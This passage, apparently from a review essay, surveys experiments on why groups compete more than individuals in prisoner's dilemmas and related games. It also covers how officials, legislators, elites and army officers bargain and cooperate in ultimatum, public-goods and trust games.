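*Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* (2007) describes an experiment with three people on each side in every condition. The researchers varied only whether a side had to settle its choice by majority vote. The players competed least when neither side voted and most when both did. When only one side voted, competition fell in between, and which side voted made no significant difference. Winquist and Larson (2004), in *Source of the discontinuity effect*, also found that facing a group and belonging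 to one each increased competition, though the evidence for belonging was stronger.

The size of the group seems to matter little. McGlynn and Harding (2009), in *Individual-group discontinuity in group-individual interactions*, had 487 students play ten-round games between two individuals or between an individual and a group of two to eight people. Games between individuals were more cooperative, but groups of eight reduced cooperation no more than groups of two. Individuals distrusted the groups, and the groups also distrusted the individuals before the first round.

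In a 2002 experiment, Morgan and Tindale asked the members of three-person groups for their own choices, then had them discuss the game and decide together. Groups competed 91 percent of the time when two members wanted to compete, but cooperated only 48 percent of the time when two wanted to cooperate, so a single competitive member often prevailed. If 30 percent of people preferred to compete and were placed in groups of three at random, about 22 percent of groups would compete under majority rule, but about 43 percent would at the rates Morgan and Tindale observed. The experiment's results fit social support for greed, but they also fit a norm of favoring one's group, which would make the competitive member's argument more persuasive.

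Groups may compete more partly because they reason better. Competing pays more in a single round, and three people may notice this sooner than one. But discussion cannot be the whole explanation. In Wildschut and Insko's experiment, groups competed more than individuals by 26 percentage points, even though group members never spoke to one another. Each member chose alone, believing that the majority of a group of about ten would decide. The researchers had also tested everyone's understanding of the payoffs beforehand and corrected any mistakes.

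Students in this experiment also rated the reasons for their choices. Group members cared more than individuals about their own earnings and about earning more than the other side, and they were more distrustful. Of the motives measured, only the wish to earn more than the other side rose and fell with competition across all conditions. That makes it a plausible cause, but students rated their motives after choosing, so some may have adjusted their reasons to fit their choice.

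### Accountability to one's own side

Under the norm-based explanation, members compete because they think their group expects it, so they should compete more when the group will learn what they did. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015) tested this with 236 female students at the University of Southampton.

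Each student sat in a separate cubicle, with two others on her side of the room and three on the opposite side. In the group condition, the three on each side formed a group and expected to share their earnings equally. In the individual condition, the three on each side were not a group. Half the students expected to meet the two others on their side afterwards to discuss what each had chosen. The rest expected to leave separately and remain anonymous. Every student then played one round against the person in the opposite cubicle. She had a minute to think, a minute to talk to her opponent over a video link and a minute to decide. The researchers also asked what she believed the others on her side wanted her to do.

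| Condition | Chose to compete | Believed their side wanted them to compete |
|---|---|---|
| Group members, accountable | 50% | 55% |
| Group members, anonymous | 26% | 50% |
| Individuals, accountable | 14% | 14% |
| Individuals, anonymous | 17% | 22% |

Accountability nearly doubled competition among group members but did not significantly change how much individuals competed. Without it, group members did not compete significantly more than individuals. Belonging to a group was enough to make students think their side wanted them to compete, but this belief was clearly linked to their choices only when they expected to answer for those choices.

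Group members also overestimated how many of their own teammates would compete. In the anonymous condition, they guessed 57 percent on average, but only 26 percent of the students in that condition did. Individuals overestimated too, though by somewhat less. A negotiator who takes a hard line to satisfy colleagues may therefore be responding to a demand that few of them would make in private.

These results are hard to reconcile with the anonymity explanation, at least for anonymity within the group. Anonymity to the other side may work differently. John Schopler and colleagues reported in 1995 that the discontinuity effect shrank when they made group members more identifiable.

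This one experiment is not strong evidence. The difference in how accountability affected groups and individuals only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.041). The subjects were all female undergraduates at one British university, and each earned £1 for the game whatever she chose. But the result is consistent with other research, reviewed by Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, which found that representatives who must answer to constituents make fewer concessions, use more contentious tactics and reach agreement less often. The effect may depend on culture. When Michele Gelfand and Anu Realo studied bargaining between groups, accountability made representatives more competitive if they were low in collectivism, the tendency to define oneself through one's group, and more cooperative if they were high in it. Their study used bargaining tasks, so the result may not apply to a prisoner's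 dilemma.

In *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity* (Pinter, Insko and colleagues, 2007), leaders who chose for a whole group and had to answer to it competed more than individuals did. A second experiment also measured how prone leaders were to guilt. Guilt-prone leaders who did not have to answer to their group competed less than those who did, and no more than individuals. Proneness to guilt thus seems to restrain leaders mainly when they are not accountable to their group. Wildschut and Insko cite research in which guilt-prone people became more competitive towards another group once the experimenters drew attention to their own group's welfare. This suggests that some members really do compete to benefit their teammates, and don't just use that as an excuse.

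Elections add another pressure, because voters can replace a representative who gives away too much. Manfred Milinski and colleagues studied this in *Humans Choose Representatives Who Enforce Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Extortion* (2016). They used the climate game from the previous section, in which players risk losing their money if their joint contributions fall short of a target. In this version, representatives contributed on behalf of their groups, which could reelect them or vote them out after each game. Voters tended to choose selfish representatives, who gave less than their fair share and held firm. Fairer players made up almost all of the shortfall, so everyone gained, but the selfish representatives and their groups gained the most.

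Electing hard bargainers did not make cooperation collapse, because other representatives preferred paying extra to risking everything. Selfish representatives could hold out only because the game had a threshold. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by making up for someone else's defection. Even with a threshold, holding out works only while enough other representatives are willing to pay.

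### Unequal power

Most of these experiments give both sides the same payoffs, but states and organizations often differ in power. Wildschut and Insko therefore compared equal and unequal games among 398 Southampton undergraduates, who each played a single round. In the equal game, each side's choice changed the other's payoff by 40 credits and its own by 20. One unequal game reduced the weaker side's influence on the stronger side's payoff from 40 credits to 20. Another raised the stronger side's influence on its own payoff from 20 to 40.

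| Position | Individuals who competed | Group members who competed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal power | 43% | 69% |
| Less influence on the other's payoff | 65% | 68% |
| More influence on the other's payoff | 84% | 87% |
| Less influence on one's own payoff | 54% | 74% |
| More influence on one's own payoff | 74% | 75% |

Overall, 74 percent of group members and 63 percent of individuals competed. In the unequal games, 80 percent of the stronger players competed, compared with 65 percent of the weaker ones. Wildschut and Insko attribute the stronger players' behavior to a greater concern with winning.

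The payoffs suggest a simpler reason, which is that stronger players had nothing to lose from mutual competition. A side's gain from mutual cooperation over mutual competition is what it receives from the other side's cooperation minus what it gives up by cooperating itself. This is 40 − 20 = 20 credits in the equal game, but for the stronger side it is zero in both unequal games (20 − 20 in one and 40 − 40 in the other). A purely selfish player on the stronger side would therefore have had even less reason than usual to cooperate. In real disputes, the stronger side can still have an interest in an agreement.

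The discontinuity effect may depend on whether power is equal. In the table, groups and individuals differed by 26 points when power was equal, but by at most 3 points in three of the four unequal positions. Wildschut and Insko conclude that the effect does not depend on equal power because their tests found no significant difference. However, with about 40 students in each cell, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, and they acknowledge that a small one may exist.

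### Where the effect weakens

If groups mainly want to come out ahead, they should compete less when competition could ruin both sides. Wolf, Insko and colleagues (2008), in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes*, tested this with the game of Chicken. As in a prisoner's dilemma, a player earns the most by competing against someone who yields, but in Chicken mutual competition is the worst result for both. A player whose opponent is certain to compete therefore does best by yielding.

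Groups competed more than individuals in an ordinary game of Chicken. In a second experiment, Wolf and colleagues tested two payoffs for mutual competition. When the payoff was very low, groups were no more competitive than individuals. They liken this to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed.

Wolf and colleagues also tested Leader and Battle of the Sexes, two games in which both sides gain from coordinating but disagree about who should benefit most. Groups and individuals alike took turns. The groups still saw themselves as separate, so awareness of being on different sides is not enough to make groups compete more than individuals.

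*Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) studied a game in which fear is the only sensible reason to attack. Each of 399 students in Japan started with 500 yen, and each side had a button. The side that pressed first paid 100 yen per person and cost the other side 400 yen per person. A later press had no effect, and if nobody pressed, everyone kept the full amount. Assuming each side is equally likely to be first when both attack, attacking pays only if the other side is more than 40 percent likely to attack. In an earlier experiment with this game, only one of 26 people attacked an opponent who had no button, while nearly half attacked when both had one.

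In an experiment by Mifune and colleagues, about 40 percent of individuals attacked other individuals, and groups of three attacked other groups at almost the same rate. Individuals did not attack groups significantly more often either, although the researchers had expected more attacks against groups because people fear them more. Only groups facing a single person behaved differently, attacking about twice as often as individuals facing individuals. One possible reason is that an attack on a group cost its members 1,200 yen in total, so a lone opponent could do more damage to the group than the group could do to that person. The groups may also have expected a lone opponent to panic and strike first. The experiment did not test either explanation.

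This game resembles a stag hunt and also has two equilibria. Mifune and colleagues suggest that the discontinuity effect may not occur in games with more than one equilibrium. But Wolf and colleagues found the effect in Chicken, which also has more than one. The games without the effect may instead have in common that a side gains little by exploiting a cooperative opponent.

Groups also respond to whether they expect to deal with an opponent again. Chester Insko and colleagues reported in 2001 that the discontinuity effect was smaller when players expected to meet the same opponent again. This result and the 2003 review's finding on opponents who reciprocate suggest that much of the effect depends on being able to exploit the other side without consequences. If so, cooperating with a group only when it cooperates should work better than cooperating unconditionally, which groups tend to exploit.

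### Teams that gain experience

Economists have found that groups can become more cooperative than individuals when they face the same kind of dilemma many times. *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Cooper and Kagel, 2023) compared 104 Ohio State undergraduates who played alone with 116 who played in teams of two. Each game had a 90 percent chance of continuing after every round, and players met a new opponent in the next game. Teammates exchanged typed messages, had to agree on a choice, and each earned the team's full payoff. The small size of the teams probably does not explain the results, since McGlynn and Harding found that pairs behave like larger groups.

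Each player earned 105 points per round if both cooperated and 75 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 175 and the cooperator earned 5. Cooperation could be sustained in equilibrium if δ was at least 0.7, and the game's δ was well above that. Cooperation was also risk dominant, since a 26 percent chance of meeting another grim-trigger player was enough to make it worthwhile.

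In the first game, both sides cooperated in the opening round 19 percent of the time when individuals played and 10 percent when teams played, a difference in the direction the discontinuity effect predicts. By the last comparable game, the rates were 37 percent for individuals and 55 percent for teams. The most conservative test gave only weak evidence that cooperation rose faster among teams (p = 0.075), but regressions that controlled for game length and experience supported that finding.

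The messages help explain the change. Teams mostly began by defecting because they feared that their opponents would defect. They often talked for several rounds, or even several games, before they tried to cooperate. Then they cooperated for a few rounds, hoping the other team would follow, which some described as leading by example. Few teams had the kind of complete strategy that game theorists assume. Instead, they started with a simple plan and improvised when the other side did something unexpected.

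Once two teams were cooperating, they rarely stopped. When both sides cooperated in the first round, 16 percent of games between individuals had left mutual cooperation by the third round, compared with 1.4 percent of games between teams. When teammates disagreed about whether to change course, they stuck with their previous choice 87 percent of the time. This caution also made teams slower than individuals to escape from mutual defection.

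To test whether merely having a teammate mattered, Cooper and Kagel ran a version in which one member of each pair decided and the other could only watch. These players behaved much like individuals, so talking and deciding together seem to account for most of the difference. The 2003 review would suggest the opposite, since it found a larger discontinuity effect when groups decided jointly.

John Kagel and Peter McGee had earlier compared teams and individuals in games with a known last round. Teams again started out less cooperative than individuals but, with experience, became more cooperative in the early rounds. In *Cooperation through communication* (2018), Kagel let opponents in such games talk freely, and both teams and individuals cooperated 95 to 100 percent of the time in the first round. They talked mainly about how much both sides would earn by cooperating and hardly mentioned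 punishment. After an early defection, restoring cooperation usually required compensating the side that had lost out.

The two lines of research differ mainly in how much practice participants get. Psychologists have typically observed a single round or one series of rounds against the same opponent, while economists have observed a dozen or so games against new opponents. The discontinuity effect may therefore be largely limited to groups that are new to a dilemma. But practice helped in games where cooperation was worth the risk and each side could see exactly what the other had done. It may not help in single-round games, where individuals cooperate less with practice.

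### Group deliberation and hawkish biases

Nearly all the subjects in these studies were students, and their groups lasted an hour or two. Political scientists have asked whether group discussion of foreign policy corrects the errors that individuals make or whether groups share them. Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, ran three large experiments on biases that can make conflict more likely. They studied reactive devaluation (thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it), the intentionality bias (the tendency to assume that harm was deliberate), and the willingness to take larger risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain.

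Groups showed these biases about as strongly as individuals did. Neither giving one member the final say nor having all members decide as equals significantly reduced them. Diverse groups were no less biased than uniform ones, and slightly more prone to disagreement. Discussion with advisers is therefore unlikely to remove a leader's biases on its own, since the advisers are likely to share them. Kertzer and colleagues measured how people judge a situation rather than how they play against another group, so their finding does not contradict the discontinuity effect. It suggests that the effect has more to do with what members want for their side, or think their side expects of them, than with a general tendency of discussion to make people more hawkish.

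## Ultimatum games played by officials and legislators

In an ultimatum game, a purely selfish responder accepts any positive offer, but ordinary people often reject low ones. According to the research that Sheffer and colleagues review, proposers in industrialized countries offer 40 to 43 percent of the money on average, and responders reject about half of the offers worth 20 to 30 percent or less. Two studies have tested whether people who bargain over policy for a living come closer to the selfish prediction, and neither found that they do.

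### Elites bargaining over $100

LeVeck and colleagues compared 102 elites, who had an average of 21 years' experience, with 132 college students. About a third of the elites worked for companies, think tanks or nongovernmental organizations, and the government group included Treasury officials, so the label "diplomats" in a UC San Diego press article, *Seasoned Policymakers Drive the Fairest Bargain of All*, is too narrow.

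Everyone played anonymously, elites with elites and students with students. The instructions in LeVeck and colleagues' *Supplementary Information Appendix* describe three games. Participants first made an offer out of $100. They then accepted or refused an offer from an earlier participant, which was meant to make them think about how a specific offer felt. Finally, they named the lowest offer they would accept. The analysis uses the first and third answers. At the end, the researchers drew one game at random and paid its two players.

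Asking for a minimum demand is an example of the strategy method, in which players say in advance what they would do in each situation that could arise. A yes or no to a single offer reveals little about where a person's limit lies, whereas a stated minimum gives the exact point. The drawback is that people may react differently to a real low offer than they expected to, so these results are not directly comparable with those of yes-or-no experiments. A deal requires an offer at least as high as the demand. (The published article prints this condition the wrong way round, but the participants' instructions had it right.)

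LeVeck and colleagues also ran the game with 1,007 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks.

| Group | Average offer | Average minimum demand | Estimated share of failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | $39 | $25 | 27% |
| Online workers | $43 | $27 | 24% |
| Elites | $43 | $31 | 29% |

The elites demanded significantly more than either the students or the online workers. They also offered more than the students, but no more than the online workers.

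Higher demands need not cause more failed deals, because offers can rise too. The last column of the table is a rough estimate, since LeVeck and colleagues report averages and standard errors but not the full distributions. It assumes that offers and demands are normally distributed and that the computer pairs people at random. On average, elite proposers offer about $12 more than elite responders demand, with a standard deviation of about $23 across pairs, so the offer falls short in roughly 29 percent of pairs. Both the elite and student figures are probably too high, because some people in each role choose exactly $50, and an offer that equals the demand makes a deal. The difference between 27 percent for students and 29 percent for elites is too small to mean much.

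Deals would fail more often if the proposers did not know what to expect. The same method gives a failure rate of about 37 percent if the elite responders are paired with the student proposers.

The elites' offers are also close to what a selfish proposer would choose. Under the same assumptions, the most profitable offer is about $46 to an elite responder and about $41 to a student. Both groups offered slightly less than these amounts. The elites may have offered more than the students only because they knew their peers would demand more. The demands are harder to explain by self-interest, because a responder who refuses $20 in an anonymous, one-shot game gives up the money and gets nothing in return.

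### Patient and strategic, but demanding

LeVeck and colleagues had expected patience and strategic reasoning to lower demands. The prize would be paid later, so more patient players should be more reluctant to lose it. Players who reason strategically should notice that a lower demand never earns less.

The researchers measured patience with the twenty choices described in the first section, each between $100 and a larger, later sum. The later sum rose step by step from $100.17 to $123.07, a format called a price list. The point at which people switch to the later payment shows how much they need to be paid to wait. The average elite needed about $2 to wait an extra month. A person who chose to wait seven times, close to the student average, would have needed more than $4.

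The researchers measured strategic reasoning with six beauty contests, the number-guessing games described in the first section. In each group of six players, the winning number was the average guess times a multiplier that ranged from 1/4 to 7/4. With a multiplier of 3/2, one step of reasoning leads to a guess of 75, which helps distinguish strategic players from those who always guess low. The researchers classified people by the number of steps that best fitted most of their guesses. Among the elites, 60 percent reasoned one step ahead, 18 percent reasoned two steps ahead, and 22 percent guessed as if at random, compared with about half of the students.

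As expected, people who were more patient or reasoned more steps ahead demanded less. In the pooled sample of elites and students, each additional choice to wait was associated with a demand about 57 cents lower. Compared with people who guessed at random, those who reasoned one step ahead demanded about $6 less, and those who reasoned two steps ahead about $10 less. LeVeck and colleagues report that the pattern holds in both groups. However, among the 91 elites with complete answers, the estimates are in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

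The elites demanded more than the students, even though they were more patient and reasoned at a higher level, which should have led them to demand less. Between elites and students with the same patience and level of reasoning, the gap in demands was about $11, compared with about $6 overall.

LeVeck and colleagues think experience explains the puzzle. Elites with more years in their field both demanded and offered more. Experience and age were closely correlated among the elites (0.84), so their data alone cannot separate the two. The online workers offer a useful comparison because they differ widely in age but do not typically have careers in policy or business strategy. According to the estimates in the appendix, a 60-year-old elite would demand about $13 more than a 35-year-old one, while the same age difference among online workers would add about $2. Age itself is therefore unlikely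 to be the main cause.

Elites may learn to demand more, people who demand more may be more likely to reach and keep high positions, or the older generation may have had different habits from the start. A single survey cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Money is another possible explanation. Only one game was paid out, so refusing a low offer cost very little in expectation, and 62 of the 92 elites who reported their income earned at least $200,000 a year. The researchers found no significant link between income and demands after adjusting for age, but they could easily have missed one because most of the elites were in the top income bracket. Larger sums might lead elites to accept less equal terms, a question covered in the later section on negotiations between states.

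### Politicians, colleagues and citizens

Sheffer and colleagues had 1,109 sitting politicians play the ultimatum game: 625 in the United States, 237 in Belgium, 96 in Switzerland, 77 in Canada and 74 in Germany. Most of the Americans held local or county office, and the others were members of national or regional parliaments. The politicians divided an imaginary 1,000 dollars, euros or francs, because paying them would have been ethically doubtful and in some places possibly illegal. Earlier experiments that compared real with imaginary money in ultimatum games mostly found little difference, although their subjects were not politicians.

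Each politician made an offer and stated a minimum demand. The researchers randomly varied whether the partner was a citizen or a fellow politician, and whether the partner belonged to the same party or a rival one. The instructions said that the partner would never learn the politician's identity.

Across all conditions, the politicians offered 544 and demanded 258 on average. Average offers ranged from 478 in Switzerland to 559 in the United States, and average demands from 234 in the United States to 348 in Germany. The comparison between parties covers 827 politicians because it leaves out Americans with no party and those whose partner had none.

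| Partner | Average offer | Average minimum demand |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen, same party | 643 | 171 |
| Citizen, rival party | 527 | 276 |
| Politician, same party | 505 | 294 |
| Politician, rival party | 449 | 343 |

Politicians favored their own party in both roles and in all five countries. With citizens, they offered 116 more to supporters of their own party than to supporters of a rival party, and demanded 105 less. With fellow politicians, these gaps were about half as large, at 56 and 49. The evidence that the gaps were smaller with politicians is weak, since the difference was only marginally significant for offers and not significant for demands.

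Sheffer and colleagues suggest that legislators learn to work across party lines because they need each other's votes, but want to keep citizens who support their own party happy. If this explanation is right, the politicians were following habits from their work even though an anonymous gift could not win them votes. They may also have considered their own supporters more deserving or expected them to be more cooperative, which the experiment cannot rule out.

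An offer of 643 to a citizen is more than an equal split, so a wish to divide the money equally cannot explain it. Nor can fear of refusal, since an offer of half would almost always be accepted. The money was imaginary, so generous offers cost the politicians nothing, and they may have wanted to look generous to researchers. In four countries, the politicians were interviewed in person. The Americans answered online and made the highest offers, so the presence of an interviewer cannot be the whole explanation.

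Both studies suggest that elites expect about a third of the money from one another. LeVeck's elites, who knew they were playing with other elites, demanded 31 percent, and politicians who faced other politicians demanded about 32 percent. The politicians' overall average was 26 percent, similar to what citizens demand in other experiments, whereas LeVeck's elites demanded more than ordinary people. It is less clear what elites expect from ordinary people, because only Sheffer and colleagues studied this, and they had no group of citizens playing the same game for comparison.

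The table also shows that the average offer to a politician from the same party exceeds the average demand by 211, compared with 106 for a politician from a rival party. Sheffer and colleagues take the smaller margin as a sign that politicians are better calibrated towards rivals, since proposers give away less to them than to members of their own party. If individual offers and demands vary about as much in both cases, the smaller margin also makes deals with rivals more likely to fail.

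### Why people refuse money

Researchers have interpreted high demands in several ways. The most common interpretation is fairness, meaning that people refuse low offers because they dislike unequal outcomes or want to punish unfair treatment. Another is spite, the wish to see the other person get less. A spiteful responder who is offered $20 prefers that both get nothing, because accepting would leave the proposer $60 ahead. Experienced bargainers may also follow a rule that has served them well at work, or refuse low offers to protect a reputation.

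People may refuse low offers in an ultimatum game out of either fairness or spite. To distinguish these motives, Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, also had 754 residents of a city in Spain and 623 university students play a dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has no say. A fair-minded dictator should share equally, while a spiteful or purely selfish one should give nothing. But a purely selfish person would never refuse a positive offer in the ultimatum game. Among people who refused every unequal offer, about 70 percent shared equally as dictators, which suggests fairness, and 15 to 17 percent gave nothing, which suggests spite.

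Other evidence suggests a larger role for spite. In *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, 263 participants refused at least one low offer, and as a group were no more helpful to others than those who refused none. Only 144 of the 263 also paid to punish someone in a second game, and these people behaved unusually altruistically. The study classifies the rest, about 45 percent of those who refused an offer, as spiteful. This share is much higher than in the Spanish samples, partly because the two studies define spite differently. *Is costly punishment altruistic?* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues, 2016) found that people with a record of extraordinary altruism outside the laboratory refused unfair offers no more often than others.

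*Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* (Espín, Exadaktylos and colleagues, 2015) found that, among 713 residents of Granada, impatient people demanded more as responders but offered less as proposers. Someone who cares about fairness should not offer less. Impatient people did not earn significantly less than others, but their partners did, as one would expect if impatient people wanted to outdo their partners.

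LeVeck's elites do not fit this profile, because they were patient and combined high demands with high offers. Spite is therefore a less likely reason for their higher demands, but it is still possible, since even a spiteful proposer has to offer more to people who demand more. A dictator game played by elites would be a better test, but neither elite study reports one.

Anger might also lead people to refuse unfair offers. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) compared the ultimatum game with an impunity game, in which a responder who refuses loses their own share but the proposer keeps theirs. Responders refused an 80:20 split 33 percent of the time in the ultimatum game and 6.5 percent of the time in the impunity game, although they reported more anger in the impunity game. They seem to have refused to reduce the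 proposer's payoff, which fits both fairness and spite. *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* argues that emotion alone can lead people to refuse. But the elites and politicians stated their demands in advance, so anger in the moment probably had little effect on their answers.

The experiment by Buskens and colleagues also shows that people refuse low offers when they have no reputation to protect. Players were anonymous, and proposers learned nothing about refusals until all 48 games were over, when they saw only their total points. Elites may still worry more than students about being identified. LeVeck and colleagues promised the elites anonymity, and note that it is unclear whether an elite would rather look tough or fair. They add that people with long careers have established reputations and should worry less about one anonymous game, yet these people demanded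 the most.

The researchers emphasize different explanations. In the UC San Diego article, co-author David Victor takes the results to mean that international bargainers care about fairness. In UC Merced's *Study: Real-World Negotiators Bargain More Fairly* (2015), Brad LeVeck describes a lesson learned on the job, that "it's beneficial to reject low offers." This is often true in a career of repeated negotiations, because people known to accept poor terms will be offered more of them. Of the four explanations, a learned rule best fits the link with experience, and it also explains why patient and strategic people would give up money in an anonymous game. But it remains a conjecture, because nobody has followed the same negotiators over time.

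### What each reading predicts for treaty talks

The reading matters because each one implies a different way to get an agreement.

| Reason for refusing a poor deal | Prediction for treaty talks |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Negotiators refuse lopsided terms even in private and even when their country would gain. A more equal division or a side payment makes agreement more likely. |
| Spite | Negotiators refuse terms that put a rival ahead but accept lopsided terms in their own favor. Increasing both sides' gains does not help if the rival still comes out ahead. |
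| A learned rule | Negotiators hold out for the kind of terms that worked in earlier talks. Deals fail more often when the two sides have learned different rules. |
| Reputation | Negotiators refuse more often when others are watching or further talks will follow, and less often in a private deal that ends the matter. |

LeVeck and colleagues apply the fairness interpretation to climate negotiations. Economists have long advised that a common global price on emissions would be the cheapest way to cut them. Diplomats have rejected this because it would heavily burden developing countries that did less to cause the problem. Rich countries have also agreed to fund adaptation in poorer ones, even though most of the benefits are local. According to LeVeck and colleagues, almost every country would gain from even a very unequal accord, so a government that blocks one resembles a responder who refuses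 $20.

One weakness of the comparison is that an ultimatum game ends when the responder refuses, while climate negotiators meet again. Even a purely selfish government in a developing country could reject poor terms, because it may get better ones at a later conference. Selfishness could also explain the adaptation funds, since a selfish proposer pays more when the other side can credibly refuse. The climate record is therefore compatible with fairness, a learned rule and reputation, and provides little evidence for favoring one over the others.

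Negotiators may also differ. *Fair is Fair* (2015) combines a laboratory bargaining experiment with archival research on British, French and German diplomacy between the world wars, and starts from the finding that some people care much more than others about what their counterparts receive. In Rathbun, Kertzer and Paradis's bargaining experiment in *Homo Diplomaticus*, self-interested people who were inclined to think hard made the most strategic offers. Such differences may not be visible in an average demand of $31, and the same terms may no longer be acceptable when a government sends a different negotiator.

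## Cooperation, trust and treaty choices among legislators, negotiators and officers

Ultimatum games measure what officials will refuse, not whether they would contribute to a joint effort, repay a favor or sign an agreement that others might break. Only a handful of studies have tested these choices on people with public roles, and most of the subjects were politicians below the national level or junior officers.

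### State legislators and a common fund

In November 2012, 37 legislators from 12 western US states played a public goods game at a training program for promising newcomers. *How Do Public Goods Providers Play Public Goods Games?* (Butler and Kousser, 2015) compared them with 31 people from a subject pool at Yale University. Players sat at tables of four or five. Each table had a fund of 100 points per player, and each player could take up to 100 points from it. The experimenters doubled whatever was left and divided it equally among the players at the table. At a table of five, a point left in the fund returned 0.4 points to the player who left it, so in equilibrium everyone takes 100.

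| Points taken, out of 100 | Legislators | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average over six games | 16 | 25 |
| Basic game | 16 | 24 |
| After four minutes of discussion | 12 | 9 |

The legislators took less on average than the students, though the difference was only marginally significant. They also varied their play less from game to game. A handful of legislators took nearly everything every time, which no student did.

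Both groups were unusually cooperative. The legislators left 84 percent of what they could have taken and the students 75 percent, whereas contributions in ordinary public goods games start at around half. The stakes help explain this. Each hundred points earned $1 for a public university of the player's choice. At a table of five, taking everything instead of nothing gained that university 60 cents and cost the other four players' universities 40 cents each, so a player who cared equally about all the universities faced no dilemma. Both groups had also just heard a short talk on the importance of cooperation, and the legislators had read in their program that the session was about building trust. The players were not anonymous, and some of the legislators would be working together again the following week.

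Discussion had a large effect on the students and a small, statistically insignificant one on the legislators. Butler and Kousser conclude that findings about the effects of discussion may not apply to policymakers. However, the legislators already withdrew so little that cutting their withdrawals by 15 points, as the students did, would have left them taking about one point each. The study also had so few subjects that the true effect on legislators could plausibly be as large as 13 points.

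In another version, a coin toss after each round decided whether the same table played again. At a table of five, each player earned 200 points a round if everyone left everything, 260 if they alone took 100, and 100 if everyone took everything. By the condition in the first section, cooperation can be an equilibrium if δ is at least (260 − 200)/(260 − 100) = 0.375, and the coin toss set δ at 0.5. Yet neither group took significantly less in the first round than in a game played once. Students in laboratory dilemmas also respond only weakly to the chance of further rounds until they have had practice.

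Legislators responded to private information. In the last pair of games, the experimenters raised the multiplier to 3 or cut it to 1.5, and sometimes told only three of the five players. Compared with when everyone knew the multiplier was 3, legislators took 39 points more when they had private knowledge of the cut and 20 points more when everyone knew of it. Students took 27 and 28 points more. Each of these estimates has a margin of error of more than 20 points, so the gap between the legislators' two figures is only weak evidence that they exploit an informational advantage.

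The version of the game explained about 1 percent of the variation in how much legislators took. Adding the player's identity raised this to 53 percent, while among students it raised the figure from 7 to 38 percent. Butler and Kousser infer that legislators are guided more by their own traits and experience than by the rules. The few legislators who always took nearly everything may account for much of the variation explained by identity, because they differ so sharply from the rest of a group of 37.

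### Reciprocity and public office

Politicians might cooperate more than students because of something they learn in office, or because cooperative people are more likely to run and win. Enemark, Gibson and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, separated these explanations by recruiting Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost an election. A very close result is largely a matter of luck, so the winners and losers should have been much alike before the vote, and any later difference between them can be attributed to the result.

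Enemark and colleagues had politicians play games that measure reciprocity, the tendency to repay good treatment in kind, and found that holding office increased it. Butler and Kousser, who cite an earlier version of the study, describe a trust game. In the usual form of this game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to send back. A selfish recipient returns nothing, so a selfish sender who expects this sends nothing.

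This is the best evidence that public office itself changes how people play, since the other studies compare groups that differ in age, income and much else. However, losing may have made the narrow losers less inclined to reciprocate, which could explain part of the gap.

Politicians may also repay favors when they have nothing more to gain from it, although legislators are usually assumed to do so to earn new ones. In *The Preference for Reciprocity in Congress*, Christian Fong tested this on members of the US Congress with a survey experiment, an analysis of how members responded to committee assignments, and a study of behavior at the end of their careers. Retiring members resemble players in a known last round, where backward induction predicts that repayment stops. Fong reports that all three kinds of evidence point to a preference for reciprocity itself. If so, a known ending should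 harm cooperation among legislators less than the equilibrium prediction implies.

Reciprocity is not always good for outsiders, however. *Measuring corruption in the field using behavioral games*, by Armand, Coutts and colleagues, describes a game played by political leaders and citizens in northern Mozambique. Citizens sent bribes to leaders who had also taken community money outside the game, and those leaders were likely to reciprocate. Two negotiators who reliably repay each other may make an agreement easier to keep, or they may both overlook violations.

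### Officers, insiders and outsiders

In *The Impact of Group Membership on Cooperation and Norm Enforcement*, Goette, Huffman and Meier tested whether Swiss army officers' trust extends beyond their own group. About one conscript in sixteen becomes an officer and then attends a four-week joint course, where the army randomly assigns everyone to a platoon. The researchers ran experiments with 228 of these officers in the third week of the course.

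Officers played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each received 20 points, worth 5 Swiss francs, and chose at the same time as the other whether to keep them or pass them all to the other. The experimenters doubled any points passed. Each officer got 40 points if both passed and 20 if both kept. If only one passed, that officer got nothing and the other got 60. The officers knew only which platoon the other person belonged to, and the researchers mailed the payments after the course ended, so nobody could retaliate.

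Sixty-nine percent of the officers cooperated when paired with someone from their own platoon, and 50 percent did when paired with someone from another platoon. No students played the same game, but in the single-round games covered earlier, about a third of students cooperated at their first attempt. By that comparison, the officers were fairly cooperative even with officers from other platoons, although their payoffs also favored cooperation.

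The officers expected 57 percent of their own platoon to cooperate and 41 percent of another platoon. Once the researchers controlled for these expectations, whether officers were playing with their own platoon or another made almost no difference to their choices. Many officers seem to have been conditional cooperators who trusted outsiders less. They also underestimated how many people in both groups would cooperate, so better information about what others would do might have raised cooperation.

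In a second experiment, a third officer with 70 points could spend up to ten of them to punish one of the two players. Each point spent took three from that player. Officers punished defection more severely if the victim belonged to their own platoon, but the defector's platoon had no visible effect on the punishment.

In *Group Membership, Competition, and Altruistic versus Antisocial Punishment*, Goette, Huffman and colleagues (2010) repeated the experiments with 297 more officers and added a small prize of 20 points for each member of the platoon that earned the most in the prisoner's dilemma. Officers gave up 20 points by cooperating, so even those certain of the prize could not gain from it. The gap between cooperation with platoon members and with outsiders still doubled, to 36 percentage points, entirely because officers cooperated more within their platoons. Cooperation with outsiders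 did not fall.

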